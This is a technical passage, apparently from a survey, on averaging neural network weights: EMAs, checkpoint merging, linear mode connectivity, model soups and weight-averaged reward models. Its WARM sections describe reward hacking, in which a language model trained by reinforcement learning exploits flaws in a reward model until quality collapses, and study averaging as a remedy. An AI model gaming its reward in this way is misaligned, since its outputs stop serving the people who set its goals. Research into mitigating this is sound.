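With β = 0.999, an EMA includes the newest update at 0.1% of its full size, one made 100 steps earlier at about 10%, and one made 1,000 steps earlier at 63%. The missing portions add up to β/(1 − β) = 999 full updates, equal to the EMA's lag. Lowering the learning rate during a run has the same drawback, since smaller steps cover less distance.

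Sandler and colleagues tested the correspondence with a ResNet-34 on ImageNet. At several points in a run with a fixed learning rate, they started side runs that followed the equivalent schedules, then compared the side runs' accuracy with that of the averaged weights. The accuracies matched closely for all three kinds of average. The weights did not match, although the midpoint and its side run were much closer together than two independent runs would be.

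They also checked the assumption about gradients. Over 1,000 steps, the length of the gradient on a fixed batch changed by less than 5%, but its direction changed by as much as about 60 degrees (a cosine of about 0.5). The gradient was far from constant, so the match in accuracy is stronger evidence for the correspondence than the derivation is.

### From checkpoint weights to update weights

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, use this correspondence to choose how much weight each checkpoint gets in an average. WSM stands for *warmup-stable and merge*: the learning rate rises briefly at the start, then stays constant, and merging checkpoints replaces the usual decay at the end.

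Take three checkpoints, w₀, w₁ and w₂, with updates u₁ = w₁ − w₀ and u₂ = w₂ − w₁ between them. Writing each checkpoint as w₀ plus the updates that followed gives

(w₀ + w₁ + w₂)/3 = w₀ + ⅔u₁ + ⅓u₂

In an average of three equally weighted checkpoints, the first update is included in two of them, so it has two thirds of its full strength. The second is included in only one, so it has one third. In general, an update's strength is the sum of the averaging weights of all the checkpoints saved after it.

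The averaging weights can also be calculated from a chosen schedule. Applying the updates at strengths of 0.5 and 0.25 requires a weight of 0.25 on the last checkpoint, 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on the middle one, and the remaining 0.5 on the first. Any schedule that never rises corresponds to exactly one set of weights, so a team can try many schedules on the same saved checkpoints without retraining.

The arithmetic is exact for any optimiser, but it only rescales updates that the run has already made. A run that had lowered its learning rate would have visited different weights and computed different gradients. Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026) study this difference in *QAM*. On a noise-free quadratic loss with ηλ = 0.5, a run that starts at 1 goes to 0.5 and then 0.25, and the equal average of these three points is 0.583. Rerunning it with the learning rate scaled by ⅔ for the first step and ⅓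 for the second ends at 0.556.

Their method reproduces the rerun exactly in this case by weighting the checkpoints 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9. They prove that the same weighting is exact for every noise-free quadratic loss. For other losses, they show that saved checkpoints do not contain enough information to reconstruct the rerun exactly.

### Can averaging replace decay?

Tian and colleagues tested merging on Ling-mini, a language model with 16.3 billion parameters that had trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. They continued training on 400 billion tokens of higher-quality data in two ways: one branch lowered the rate, and the other kept it constant and merged its checkpoints. The average benchmark scores for the best model from each method were:

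| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Lower the learning rate | 62.67 |
| Merge with EMA weights | 63.01 |
| Merge with equal weights | 63.95 |
| Merge with weights that mimic the decay branch's schedule | 64.06 |

That schedule falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so the corresponding merge gives older checkpoints more weight. An EMA instead concentrates its weight on a few recent checkpoints, which limits how much noise it can cancel.

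The merged model did not outperform the decayed one on every measure. Its language-modelling loss was higher, at 0.697 against 0.675. Tian and colleagues also chose the best checkpoints using the same benchmarks that they report. On ordinary pre-training data, the merged models performed about as well as runs that had lowered their learning rates.

Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Pretraining*, also found that averaging could nearly replace decay. They trained language models with 150 and 300 million parameters on up to about 106 billion tokens. They tuned a separate run with a cosine schedule for each of several training lengths, then compared these runs with one long run that used a constant learning rate and an EMA. The EMA's half-life grew with the run, staying at 4% of the steps taken so far.

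The constant-rate run kept the settings chosen for it at an early point. From then on, the smaller model's EMA had a validation loss at most 0.0051 above that of the tuned cosine runs. The larger model's EMA had a lower loss than the cosine runs at every length tested. With much larger batches, which have less gradient noise, the constant rate with an EMA beat the cosine schedule at nearly every length. This fits the bowl model, in which decay helps a low-noise run little but still slows it down.

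*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* tested averaging more broadly, with less favourable results. It covers seven AlgoPerf tasks: predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing medical scans, classifying images, predicting properties of graphs, translating text, and recognising speech with two different networks. The baseline was a well-tuned optimiser with a cosine learning-rate schedule. Both an EMA and an equal average of recent checkpoints reached AlgoPerf's target scores in 78% of the baseline's steps on average. The estimated training time for the whole suite fell from 636 GPU hours to 540 with the EMA and 548 with the equal average. Averaging windows of around 1% of the training budget worked best.

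Some of that saving depends on the baseline's schedule. Averaged weights from the middle of a long run performed about as well as a separate run with a shorter schedule. A team that knew in advance how long to train could therefore have achieved much of the same saving by lowering the learning rate sooner. Averaging produces a similar model without the team having to know the right length in advance.

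With a fixed budget, averaging on top of the cosine schedule improved the best validation scores only slightly. On the click-prediction task, the loss fell from 0.1237 to 0.1235. The largest improvement was in translation. Averaging at a constant learning rate gave worse results than learning-rate decay on every task except scan reconstruction, where the scores varied a lot between runs. It reached the target score on two tasks, but later than the other methods.

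The language-model and AlgoPerf results come from different tasks, averaging windows and tuning, so they do not directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that averaging can replace learning-rate decay in some language-model training but may not do so for other tasks.

### When the learning rate is already low

In the bowl model, learning-rate decay and averaging remove much of the same noise. In a direction where ηλ is 0.01 and the noise has variance v, an EMA with β = 0.999 removes 91% of v. If the run first lowers its learning rate tenfold and the noise settles at its new level, only about a tenth of v remains. The weights also change more slowly, so the correlation between successive steps rises from 0.99 to 0.999. The same EMA then removes only half of the remaining variance, or 0.05v, compared with 0.91v without the decay.

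Experiments also show that averaging adds little when the learning rate decays. In an AlgoPerf speech-recognition task, averaging helped a great deal at a constant learning rate but barely changed the final result when the rate fell to zero. Tian and colleagues merged checkpoints from runs whose rate was already falling and found no improvement. When the rate was lowered after merging instead, the merged model started ahead of an ordinary checkpoint but finished no better after the same decay.

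Learning-rate decay does not always provide the full benefit of averaging. In image experiments by Morales-Brotons and colleagues, the EMA beat networks whose learning rate had already fallen to zero, apparently because training with an EMA could stop before the low-rate phase did harm. Like single-run averaging, decay does not remove run-level error.

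## When separately trained networks can be averaged

Averaging the weights of separate runs reduces run-level error only if the weights halfway between the runs also make a good network. These halfway weights usually perform very badly when the runs start from different random initializations.

### The same function with different weights

The units in a hidden layer have no fixed order. If two units swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function, a property called *permutation symmetry*.

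Take a network with one input, x, and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by its own weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs together. With weights of 3 and −1, it computes

max(0, 3x) + max(0, −x)

A copy with the units swapped has weights of −1 and 3 and computes the same function. Averaging the two networks gives both units a weight of 1, so the result is 2 × max(0, x). For an input of 1, both networks output 3, but the averaged network outputs 2. For an input of −1, both output 1, but the averaged network outputs 0. Because the two networks always give the same output, they have no differing errors for averaging to cancel, and it only makes the result worse.

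The units in a 512-unit layer can be ordered in about 10^1166 ways. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts 10^55109 equivalent arrangements for ResNet-50. The random seed alone determines which arrangement a run ends up in. Two runs from different random starts may therefore learn similar features but store them in different places, and averaging their weights then mixes unrelated features.

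### The loss on the line between two networks

To find out whether two networks can be averaged, researchers measure the loss along the straight line between their weights, w₁ and w₂. The *loss barrier* is the highest loss on that line minus the mean loss of the two networks:

barrier = max over α from 0 to 1 of L(αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂) − ½[L(w₁) + L(w₂)]

Two networks have *linear mode connectivity* if the barrier on the straight line between them is close to zero. The path has to be straight because the average is the midpoint of that line. Earlier work had found curved paths of low loss between independently trained networks, but these paths do not pass through the average.

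A barrier near zero means only that averaging does little harm. The maximum loss along the line includes the end points, so the barrier is about zero both when the loss is flat, in which case averaging doesn't help, and when it dips in the middle, in which case averaging does.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested how much training two runs must share before they can be averaged. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random changes to the images. They then measured the error rate at 30 points along the line between the finished copies' weights, and counted a rise in error of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier.

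With k = 0, the copies shared only their random starting weights. For every network except LeNet, a small one for recognising handwritten digits, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. Sharing some early training removed the barrier:

| Network | Dataset | Shared training needed | Share of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | None | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 steps | 1.5% |
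| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 28 epochs | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18 epochs | 20% |

These figures measure error on test images. On the training images, ResNet-50's barrier took longer to disappear, and Inception-v3's barrier remained at every splitting point tested.

Copies that split later have low barriers between them because of the network's state at the split, not because they have less time left to move apart. Frankle and colleagues tested this on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by restarting the learning rate schedule at the split and training the copies for a full-length run. The barriers were just as low as without the extra training.

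Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) show in *The Butterfly Effect* that training is most sensitive to small changes early on. They trained two copies of a network on the same data in the same order and changed one copy slightly at a chosen moment. At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier. The same small changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only a very large change, about 10% of the scale of the starting weights, still produced a barrier. A longer learning-rate warm-up, larger batches and a wider, shallower network made training more stable, but even a wide network with a long warm-up had barriers when the change came at the start.

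More shared training does not always make networks easier to average. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language model MultiBERT from checkpoints taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of the five language tasks, the barriers were largest when fine-tuning started from the last checkpoint. They speculate that the model had overfitted during the longest pre-training, which made it easier to disrupt.

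### Putting the units back in order

If networks differed only in the order of their units, two of them could be averaged after reordering one to match the other. Ainsworth and colleagues tried three ways to do this. The first matches units that respond similarly to the same data. The second uses only the weights. It goes through the layers one at a time, finds the order that best matches the other network, and repeats until nothing improves, which takes seconds to minutes. The third trains the matching to lower the loss of the averaged network, which gives the best results but takes far more computation.

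Weight matching removed the barrier between two ResNet-20 networks trained from different random starts only when the networks were much wider than usual. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) reports a much larger performance loss from weight matching than Ainsworth and colleagues had found.

Even where matching works well, an equal average may not be the best mixture. In *BUMP*'s experiments with ResNet-20 networks 16 times the normal width, moving one network a tenth of the way towards its matched partner raised accuracy by 0.18 points on average. Accuracy then fell as the mixture approached the midpoint.

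Matching also works less well for more than two networks. In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) trained five ResNet-20 networks from different starts and mixed their weights in random proportions. On CIFAR-100, the mixtures were 68 percentage points less accurate than the individual networks. Matching every network to the first reduced the gap to 45 points, and matching all five to one another reduced it to 41.

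Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have further symmetries. For example, the signals passing between layers can be rotated if the surrounding weights are rotated to compensate. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) accounted for these symmetries and found the first straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained vision transformers and between GPT-2 language models. *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?* (Zhang, Theus and colleagues, 2025) applied these methods to small GPT-2 models trained from scratch, but mixing the weights never lowered the loss.

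Another approach is to remove the symmetry before training. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), Lim and colleagues fixed some of each unit's weights in advance so the units were no longer interchangeable, and obtained linear connectivity without matching.

Unit order is probably only part of the problem. When Kwok and colleagues applied weight matching to copies that had diverged from the same starting weights, it did not lower the barriers. Pairs of copies with higher barriers between them also differed more in their internal responses to the same images. A better matching method might still succeed, but this evidence suggests that the copies had learned different functions rather than the same function with its units in a different order.

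### Different enough to help, close enough to average

The networks must differ enough for their errors to cancel, but their weights must stay close enough together for averaging to work. Ramé and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between covariance and locality.

Zhang and colleagues studied how training settings affect this balance. They trained a network at a constant learning rate and saved checkpoints. From each checkpoint, they trained two copies with different randomness while lowering the learning rate, then averaged the copies' weights. For CIFAR-100, the shared part of training lasted up to 2,000 epochs and the separate part only 30.

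They summarise the settings in one number, the *effective noise scale*:

learning rate / [batch size × (1 − momentum)]

*Momentum* is the fraction of each step's direction that carries over into the next step. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves the noise scale unchanged.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, averaging raised accuracy by a median of 1.2 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.2, but by only 0.2 points at a rate of 0.01. Single networks were about 75% accurate at both rates, so better individual networks do not explain the difference. The gain was also larger with smaller batches, with a median of 1 point for batches of 16 images and almost nothing for batches of 256.

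More noise helps only up to a point. Raising the learning rate increased the gain with batches of 128 or 256, but steadily reduced it with batches of 16, where the noise was already high. When Zhang and colleagues plotted all the results against the noise scale, the curves lined up, rising to a peak and then falling.

At low noise, the two copies learn very similar internal features, so averaging them helps little. At higher noise, the features differ more and averaging helps more. At very high noise, training becomes unstable or the copies can no longer be averaged.

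The largest gain from averaging does not necessarily give the best model. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the image model CLIP on satellite photographs, the gain grew almost in proportion to the learning rate. But the highest rate also produced the worst single models, and a moderate rate produced the most accurate average.

Some of the error that averaging removed was probably within-run noise. When Zhang and colleagues also applied SWA within each copy before averaging the two, averaging across the copies helped less, and the final accuracy was about the same as without SWA. For runs that separate so late, averaging checkpoints of a single run may give much of the same benefit.

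### Keeping a population together

Instead of giving runs a shared start, a team can keep pulling them together during training. Jolicoeur-Martineau, Gervais and colleagues (2023), in *PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)*, train several networks from different random starts, each with its own data order, image changes and regularisation (measures against overfitting). After every 10 steps, the program moves each network slightly towards the population's mean:

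new weights = 0.99 × own weights + 0.01 × population mean

During training, the method pulls the networks in the population toward one another. It weakens this pull as the learning rate falls, because the smaller training steps would otherwise do too little to keep the networks different. After training, it averages the whole population into one network.

At full strength, and with nothing else acting on the weights, the pull would shrink the differences between the random starts to 5% of their initial size in 3,000 steps, or about four of the 300 epochs in the CIFAR experiments. The members are not strictly independent runs, since each one keeps receiving weights from the others.

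The table compares the average of a PAPA population with independently trained networks. The populations had ten members on the CIFAR datasets and three on ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Best independent network | PAPA average | Prediction ensemble of independent networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 94.0% | 94.8% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 96.8% | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 77.8% | 79.4% | 82.2% |
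| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 82.1% | 84.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.8% | 78.4% | 78.7% |

Averaging the weights of the independent networks failed. Even after permutation matching, the averaged networks were only 1% to 45% accurate, compared with 73% to 81% for the original networks.

The pull makes averaging possible but also makes the members more alike. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a prediction ensemble of the PAPA members scored 82.2%, almost the same as their weight average, because the members were so close together. An ensemble of independently trained networks scored 2.1 points higher, so the PAPA members must have had more of their errors in common.

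Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues also compared ten PAPA networks, trained for 300 epochs each, with one network trained for 3,000. With varied image changes and regularisation, PAPA led on CIFAR-100 by 1.9 points for VGG-16 and 2.2 for ResNet-18. Without them, it led by 1.9 points for VGG-16 but was behind by 0.1 for ResNet-18.

The long run in this comparison used no checkpoint averaging, which favours PAPA. In a separate experiment with five networks on CIFAR-100, SWA alone raised the mean accuracy of independent networks from 79.35% to 80.77%. Adding a variant of PAPA that replaces all members with their average every few epochs raised it to 81.88%. SWA therefore provided more than half of the combined gain, and the PAPA variant added the other 1.11 percentage points.

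### What connected networks give up

PAPA changes the training of every member, so it does not isolate how much keeping networks averageable hurts performance. Lion and colleagues measured this more directly by building several prediction ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks, some confined to one *basin* and some not. A basin is a region of low loss in which straight lines between good networks have no barrier. Comparing the ensembles shows how far the members' errors cancel, even when their weights cannot be averaged.

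The independent ensemble used five random starts. The shared-start ensemble used five copies of one network, which was trained past the point where barriers disappear before the copies finished training with different data orders. A third ensemble used five widely spaced checkpoints from one run at a constant learning rate. All three had the same training budget.

| Dataset | One network | Independent ensemble | Shared-start ensemble | Single-run ensemble |
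|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.01% | 94.43% | 94.17% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.44% | 78.15% | 75.92% | 74.95% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.36% | 62.85% | 59.83% | 58.36% |

On CIFAR-100, the shared-start ensemble achieved 53% of the independent ensemble's improvement over one network, and the single-run ensemble achieved 32%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 82% and 70%. Copies that split earlier were more varied but less well connected.

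Lion and colleagues also mixed the members' weights in random proportions. On CIFAR-100, mixtures of checkpoints from one run were 3.3 points more accurate than the checkpoints themselves, while mixtures of shared-start copies were 0.9 points more accurate than the copies. The single-run gain was larger probably because a constant learning rate leaves more noise in each checkpoint. This larger gain does not necessarily produce a better final network, because the checkpoints started from a lower accuracy.

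They then tested whether networks in one basin could form an ensemble as accurate as the independently trained one. They used *distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate another's predictions. Each copy began from the shared start but learned mainly to imitate a different member of the independent ensemble. The resulting networks stayed connected or nearly connected. Their ensembles scored 77.56% on CIFAR-100 and 62.61% on Tiny ImageNet, recovering 74% and 92%, respectively, of the accuracy lost by sharing a start.

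Much of this recovery came from better individual networks rather than more varied ones. On CIFAR-100, distillation raised the members' mean accuracy from 73.53% to 75.33%, while the ensemble's advantage over its members fell from 2.4 to 2.2 points. Lion and colleagues note that distillation improved independent members by about as much but barely improved their ensemble. They infer that the connected networks gained knowledge from the other basins. Vision transformers recovered less of the lost accuracy, 43% on CIFAR-100 and 62% on Tiny ImageNet.

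Reaching this accuracy through distillation takes a lot of compute, because a team must first train the independent ensemble. The distillation result shows that good connected ensembles exist, but ordinary training from a shared start did not produce them.

### The errors that a shared start leaves

A shared start splits run-level error, R, into two parts. Let R₀ be the part that the shared training fixes and later training does not remove, and R₁ the part that arises after the runs separate. All the runs carry the same R₀, so averaging N of them leaves an expected excess loss of

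B + R₀ + (R₁ + W)/N

where B is the shared bias and W the within-run noise. In the earlier example, W was 0.6 and R was 0.4, and ten fully independent runs left 0.10, not counting B. If a quarter of R comes from the shared start, ten runs leave 0.19. If three quarters of it does, they leave 0.37. A single-run average with five effective checkpoints leaves 0.52.

Splitting the runs earlier makes R₀ smaller, but splitting them too early brings back the barrier, and the formula no longer applies. Fine-tuning runs usually split after pre-training is complete, so R₀ includes any chance error from pre-training that fine-tuning does not correct.

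## Averaging independently fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning runs are the easiest independent runs to average, because they start from the same fully pretrained model and usually have no loss barrier between them. Many teams have spare runs from a hyperparameter search, and in 2022 Wortsman and colleagues proposed averaging these runs instead of keeping only the best.

### Uniform and greedy soups

A *uniform soup* is the equal average of all the runs. A *greedy soup* leaves some of them out:

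1. Sort the runs by validation accuracy, and start the soup with the best one.
2. Average the next run in with those already in the soup.
3. Keep that run if validation accuracy does not fall. Otherwise, remove it.
4. Repeat until every run has had a turn.

A greedy soup scores at least as well as the best single run on the validation data, because it starts from that run and adds another only if the validation score does not drop. It can still score below the best single run on new data, since a run may pass the validation check by luck. The procedure requires one evaluation per run and no further training.

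In their main experiment, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a version of CLIP on ImageNet 72 times, randomly choosing the learning rate, weight decay, training length, label smoothing and image augmentation. They set aside about 2% of the training images to choose models for the greedy soup. They tested every model on ImageNet and on five datasets with distribution shifts, including one of sketches.

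| Model | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single run on ImageNet | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Second-best run on ImageNet | 79.89% | 43.87% |
| Prediction ensemble | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Greedy prediction ensemble | 81.90% | 49.44% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |

The greedy soup contained five of the 72 runs. It beat the best run by 0.65 percentage points on ImageNet and by 2.9 on the distribution-shifted datasets. The uniform soup was slightly worse than the best run on ImageNet but 3.6 points better on the shifted datasets. The larger gains on shifted data fit the argument that variance is larger on unfamiliar inputs, so averaging can remove more error there.

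The results on the shifted datasets probably exaggerate the benefit of averaging, though. The two best runs on ImageNet differ by four points under distribution shift, so ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to which run will perform well there. A soup gains partly because it does not depend on picking a single run by its ImageNet accuracy.

In a second experiment, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a much larger image model, ViT-G, 58 times, and the greedy soup kept 14 of the runs. It scored 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time, and 85.02% on the shifted datasets. The run with the best validation accuracy scored 90.72% and 84.38%. Even using the test results to pick the best run for each test set gave only 90.78% and 84.68%.

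Each model in this soup was an average over a single run. Wortsman and colleagues kept two EMAs of each run, one with a decay factor of 0.999 and one with a far longer memory. The longer EMA generally gave the most accurate single models, but soups made from the shorter EMAs were better. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' calculation that averaging across runs already removes much of the within-run noise, so each run needs less averaging of its own.

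Gains on text were smaller. With 32 fine-tuning runs per task, the greedy soup of the language model BERT improved on the best run by 0.7 and 0.5 points on two tasks and matched it on two others.

### When some runs are bad

A uniform soup gives bad runs the same weight as good ones. Even when all the runs lie in one bowl, a run that is much noisier than the rest makes an equal average worse. Wortsman and colleagues found that there can also be a barrier between runs with high learning rates and the others, and including those runs then raises the soup's error more than their own error would suggest. These runs also tend to be less accurate, so they come late in the sorted list, when the soup already contains several good runs, and the validation test rejects them. In the experiments with CLIP and a similar model, ALIGN, the uniform soup beat the best single run only for ALIGN, where all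 12 runs were accurate.

The order of the list matters somewhat. When Wortsman and colleagues applied the greedy procedure to the CLIP runs in random order, ImageNet accuracy fell from 81.03% to 80.79%, while accuracy under distribution shift rose from 50.75% to 51.30%. The procedure optimises accuracy on data like the validation set, and the models that are best for such data are not necessarily the best for unfamiliar data.

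Accurate runs still have to differ from one another for averaging to help. Wortsman and colleagues measured how each run's weights changed from the shared starting point, then calculated the angle between the changes for pairs of runs. Averaging helped more when the angle was closer to 90 degrees, where the two changes are uncorrelated. Pairs with different seeds, learning rates or image augmentation had larger angles.

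### When a soup matches an ensemble

Wortsman and colleagues also derived an approximation for the difference in cross-entropy loss between a soup and a prediction ensemble. For the midpoint of two runs, it is

soup loss − ensemble loss ≈ ⅛ × (V − H)

H is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between the runs. It is positive where the loss is bowl-shaped, which favours the soup. V measures how much the difference between the two runs' scores varies across classes, with each class weighted by the probability the soup gives it. V is never negative, so it can only favour the ensemble. It is small if the runs agree. It is also small if the soup is confident, because one class then has nearly all the weight.

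A soup can therefore match an ensemble even when the averaged models disagree, provided that the soup's predictions are confident. The approximation predicted the measured differences well at moderate learning rates. Wortsman and colleagues did not expect it to hold at the highest rate, where the runs end up far from the starting weights.

An ensemble's confidence scores are usually closer to its actual accuracy than a single network's are, but soups lack this advantage. A soup of 20 runs that differed only in their seeds did not show the improvement.

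### Reward models trained on wrong labels

Benchmark scores show that averaging separate runs removes some error, but they don't show the source of that error. Research on reward models can trace part of it to wrong labels in the training data. A *reward model* is a network that scores a language model's answers. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Developers then use its scores to train the language model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely.

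People often disagree about which answer is better, so the labels contain many mistakes. The language model can also drift towards answers that score well because of a flaw in the reward model, a problem known as *reward hacking*. *WARM* (2024), short for weight-averaged reward models, proposes a remedy in three steps:

1. Start all the reward models from the same pretrained language model, with the same final scoring layer. The team trains this layer separately beforehand, so that fine-tuning disturbs the other weights less.
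2. Fine-tune each reward model on the preference data with somewhat different settings.
3. Average their final weights.

The runs differ in data order, learning rate and dropout (the share of units that training switches off at random). Some also start from different checkpoints. Before reward training, the team fine-tuned the language model on good summaries for 12,000 steps, then started different reward models from the checkpoints at 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps, a variation it calls *Baklava*. If every reward model started from the same checkpoint, they would all inherit the same noise. With Baklava, some of this noise differs between models, so averaging can reduce it.

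The reward models scored summaries of Reddit posts. A larger language model, PaLM-L, supplied the preference labels in place of people. To study label noise, the *WARM* team swapped the labels on 25% of the training pairs and trained two reward models with the same settings but different data orders. It then compared their weight average with their prediction ensemble:

| Test data | Weight average compared with ensemble |
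|---|---|
| Training pairs with swapped labels | Reproduces far fewer of the wrong labels |
| Training pairs with correct labels | Slightly less accurate |
| New pairs of the same kind | Similar or slightly more accurate |
| New pairs from different language models | More accurate |

In the main example, each reward model reproduced a little under half of the swapped labels. Each was right about 77% of the time on new pairs of the same kind, so without memorisation it would have agreed with roughly 23% of the swapped labels. Memorisation presumably explains most of the difference.

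The benefit on new data was much smaller than the reduction in memorisation. In this example, the single models, the ensemble and the weight average all scored within about a percentage point of one another on the pairs from different language models.

### Why averaging weights weakens memorisation

Each run memorises wrong labels partly in its own way. *WARM* models this with a two-layer network whose first layer detects features and whose second layer turns them into a score. Nearly every run learns the general features, but only some runs learn the features specific to particular training examples.

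Suppose runs A and B both learn a general feature, and A also learns a quirk that makes it reproduce the wrong label on one mislabeled example. On that example, the general feature adds 1 to the score and the quirk subtracts 3. The correct label corresponds to a positive score, so A is wrong with a score of −2 and B is right with a score of 1.

The prediction ensemble scores −0.5, the mean of the two models' scores, so it still gives the wrong label. Averaging the weights halves the quirk in each of the two layers, which leaves it at a quarter of its original strength. The general feature keeps its full strength because both runs have it. The weight average therefore scores 1 − ¾ = 0.25, which gives the correct label.

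Let p be the probability that a run learns a given feature. With many runs, the feature's strength is p in the ensemble and p² in the weight average. A general feature with p = 0.9 is therefore 9 times as strong as a quirk with p = 0.1 in the ensemble, but 81 times as strong in the weight average. In a network with L layers, the strength in the weight average is p^L.

The toy network with output a × b × x has the same gap between averaging weights and averaging outputs. Here the gap mainly affects features that the runs don't share, and many of those are mistakes, so it may not be the disadvantage of weight averaging that it is usually considered to be.

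Weight averaging weakens mistakes, but it also weakens anything true that few runs learned, because it cannot separate the two. That may be why the weight average was slightly worse on the correctly labelled training pairs. The theory also makes the strong assumptions that features do not overlap, that each run learns a feature completely or not at all, and that a given feature occupies the same place in every run.

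A feature that every run learns has p = 1, so neither method weakens it. If all the reward models prefer longer summaries, for example, *WARM* predicts that their average will keep this shared bias. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise concludes that weight-averaged reward models are more robust under distribution shift but still have blind spots that a language model can exploit.

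### Training a language model with the averaged reward

*WARM* then used the reward models to train a language model to write summaries. A separate, larger reward model scored the summaries during training to measure their quality. The scores rose at first and later collapsed, a sign of reward hacking. Averaging more reward models delayed the collapse.

On summarization, a language model trained with an average of six reward models won 79.4% of the time against one trained with the best single reward model. PaLM-L judged the summaries, with each pair presented in both orders. PaLM-L had also produced the labels used to train the reward models, so the result measures how well each language model's summaries matched PaLM-L's preferences. People might have judged differently, particularly where PaLM-L is biased.

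Other details of the comparison also favoured the average. The team had trained ten reward models and averaged the six most accurate, so the average drew on far more reward-model training. The winning language model had trained for 3,500 steps and the losing one for 3,000. The team used the 3,500-step model as a reference because it had the highest win rate against the untrained starting model, 99.8%. Averaging all ten reward models delayed reward hacking further but did not improve the best result. The team suspects the other four were too inaccurate to help.

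### Memorisation in checkpoints of one run

*WARM* also tested averaging two checkpoints of a single reward-model run, taken at 8,000 and 10,000 steps. This improved accuracy less than averaging separate runs did. The paper's explanation is that early checkpoints are less accurate and late ones are too similar. The labels in this test had not been swapped, so the result does not show whether averaging checkpoints weakens memorisation.

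A later checkpoint probably keeps most of the wrong labels the run memorised earlier. In the two-layer example, if both checkpoints contain A's quirk at full strength, so does their average. Averaging weakens only the quirks the run picks up or loses between the two checkpoints.

Suppose a run has memorised 40 of 100 wrong labels at one checkpoint, and the same 40 plus five more at the next. Averaging the two checkpoints can then weaken the memorisation of only those five. Two separate runs that each memorise 45 of the labels at random would share about 20, leaving about 25 in each run whose memorisation averaging could weaken. Real runs probably share more than 20, because some wrong labels are easier to memorise than others.

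A single-run average can limit memorisation in another way, by using checkpoints saved before most of it happens. The early EMA of Morales-Brotons and colleagues did this on mislabelled photographs. So the argument against single-run averages applies mainly to late checkpoints. Repeating the swapped-label experiment with checkpoints from several stages of one run would test this.

### Cross-run averages in language models

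Developers of language models now average separate runs in the late stages of training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. After pre-training, the developers continued with a shorter stage of *mid-training* on higher-quality data, lowering the learning rate to zero. For each of six data mixes, they ran this stage three times from the same 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the data order. The table shows how many points the average of the three runs gained over the best single one:

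| Data mix | Multiple-choice tests | Tests with written answers | MMLU | Mathematics sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.4 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +3.0 |
| B | +2.0 | +0.2 | +1.2 | +4.0 |
| C | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 | 0 |
| D | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| E | +1.9 | +1.1 | +0.9 | −17.5 |
| F | +0.8 | +0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |

The average was better in 21 of the 24 comparisons and tied in two. In the remaining comparison, mathematics on mix E, the score fell from 60.5 to 43.0. The report does not discuss this drop, and the developers write that averaging was consistently equal or better. The mathematics sample has only 200 questions, so chance could explain changes of a few points, but it is unlikely to explain a drop of 35 questions.

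The developers released the average of three such runs as the final 7-billion-parameter base model. For the models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, they averaged three runs of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion, which worked better than averaging only the three shorter runs.

The extra runs take little compute compared with pre-training. For the smaller model, two runs of 50 billion tokens add 2.5% to the 4 trillion tokens of pre-training. But *2 OLMo 2 Furious* compares the average only with single runs of 50 billion tokens, not with one run of 150 billion tokens or an average of one run's checkpoints. Huang and colleagues use such a checkpoint average as a baseline in their own mid-training experiments. Since the learning rate had fallen to zero, averaging the last checkpoints of one run would probably have helped little.

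Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, report a larger gain for a one-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. They continued training from the same base model three times on a mixture of about 6 billion high-quality tokens, with different data orders and learning rates, and gave the three resulting models equal weight in the average. The table shows scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, with the model answering directly and with a prompt that makes it reason first.

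| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61.8% | 59.2% |
| Run A | 67.4% | 73.0% |
| Run B | 66.2% | 74.6% |
| Run C | 64.0% | 71.6% |
| Average of the three | 68.4% | 80.2% |

With reasoning, the averaged model solved 28 more problems than the best single run. Without it, the difference was only five problems, which could easily be chance.

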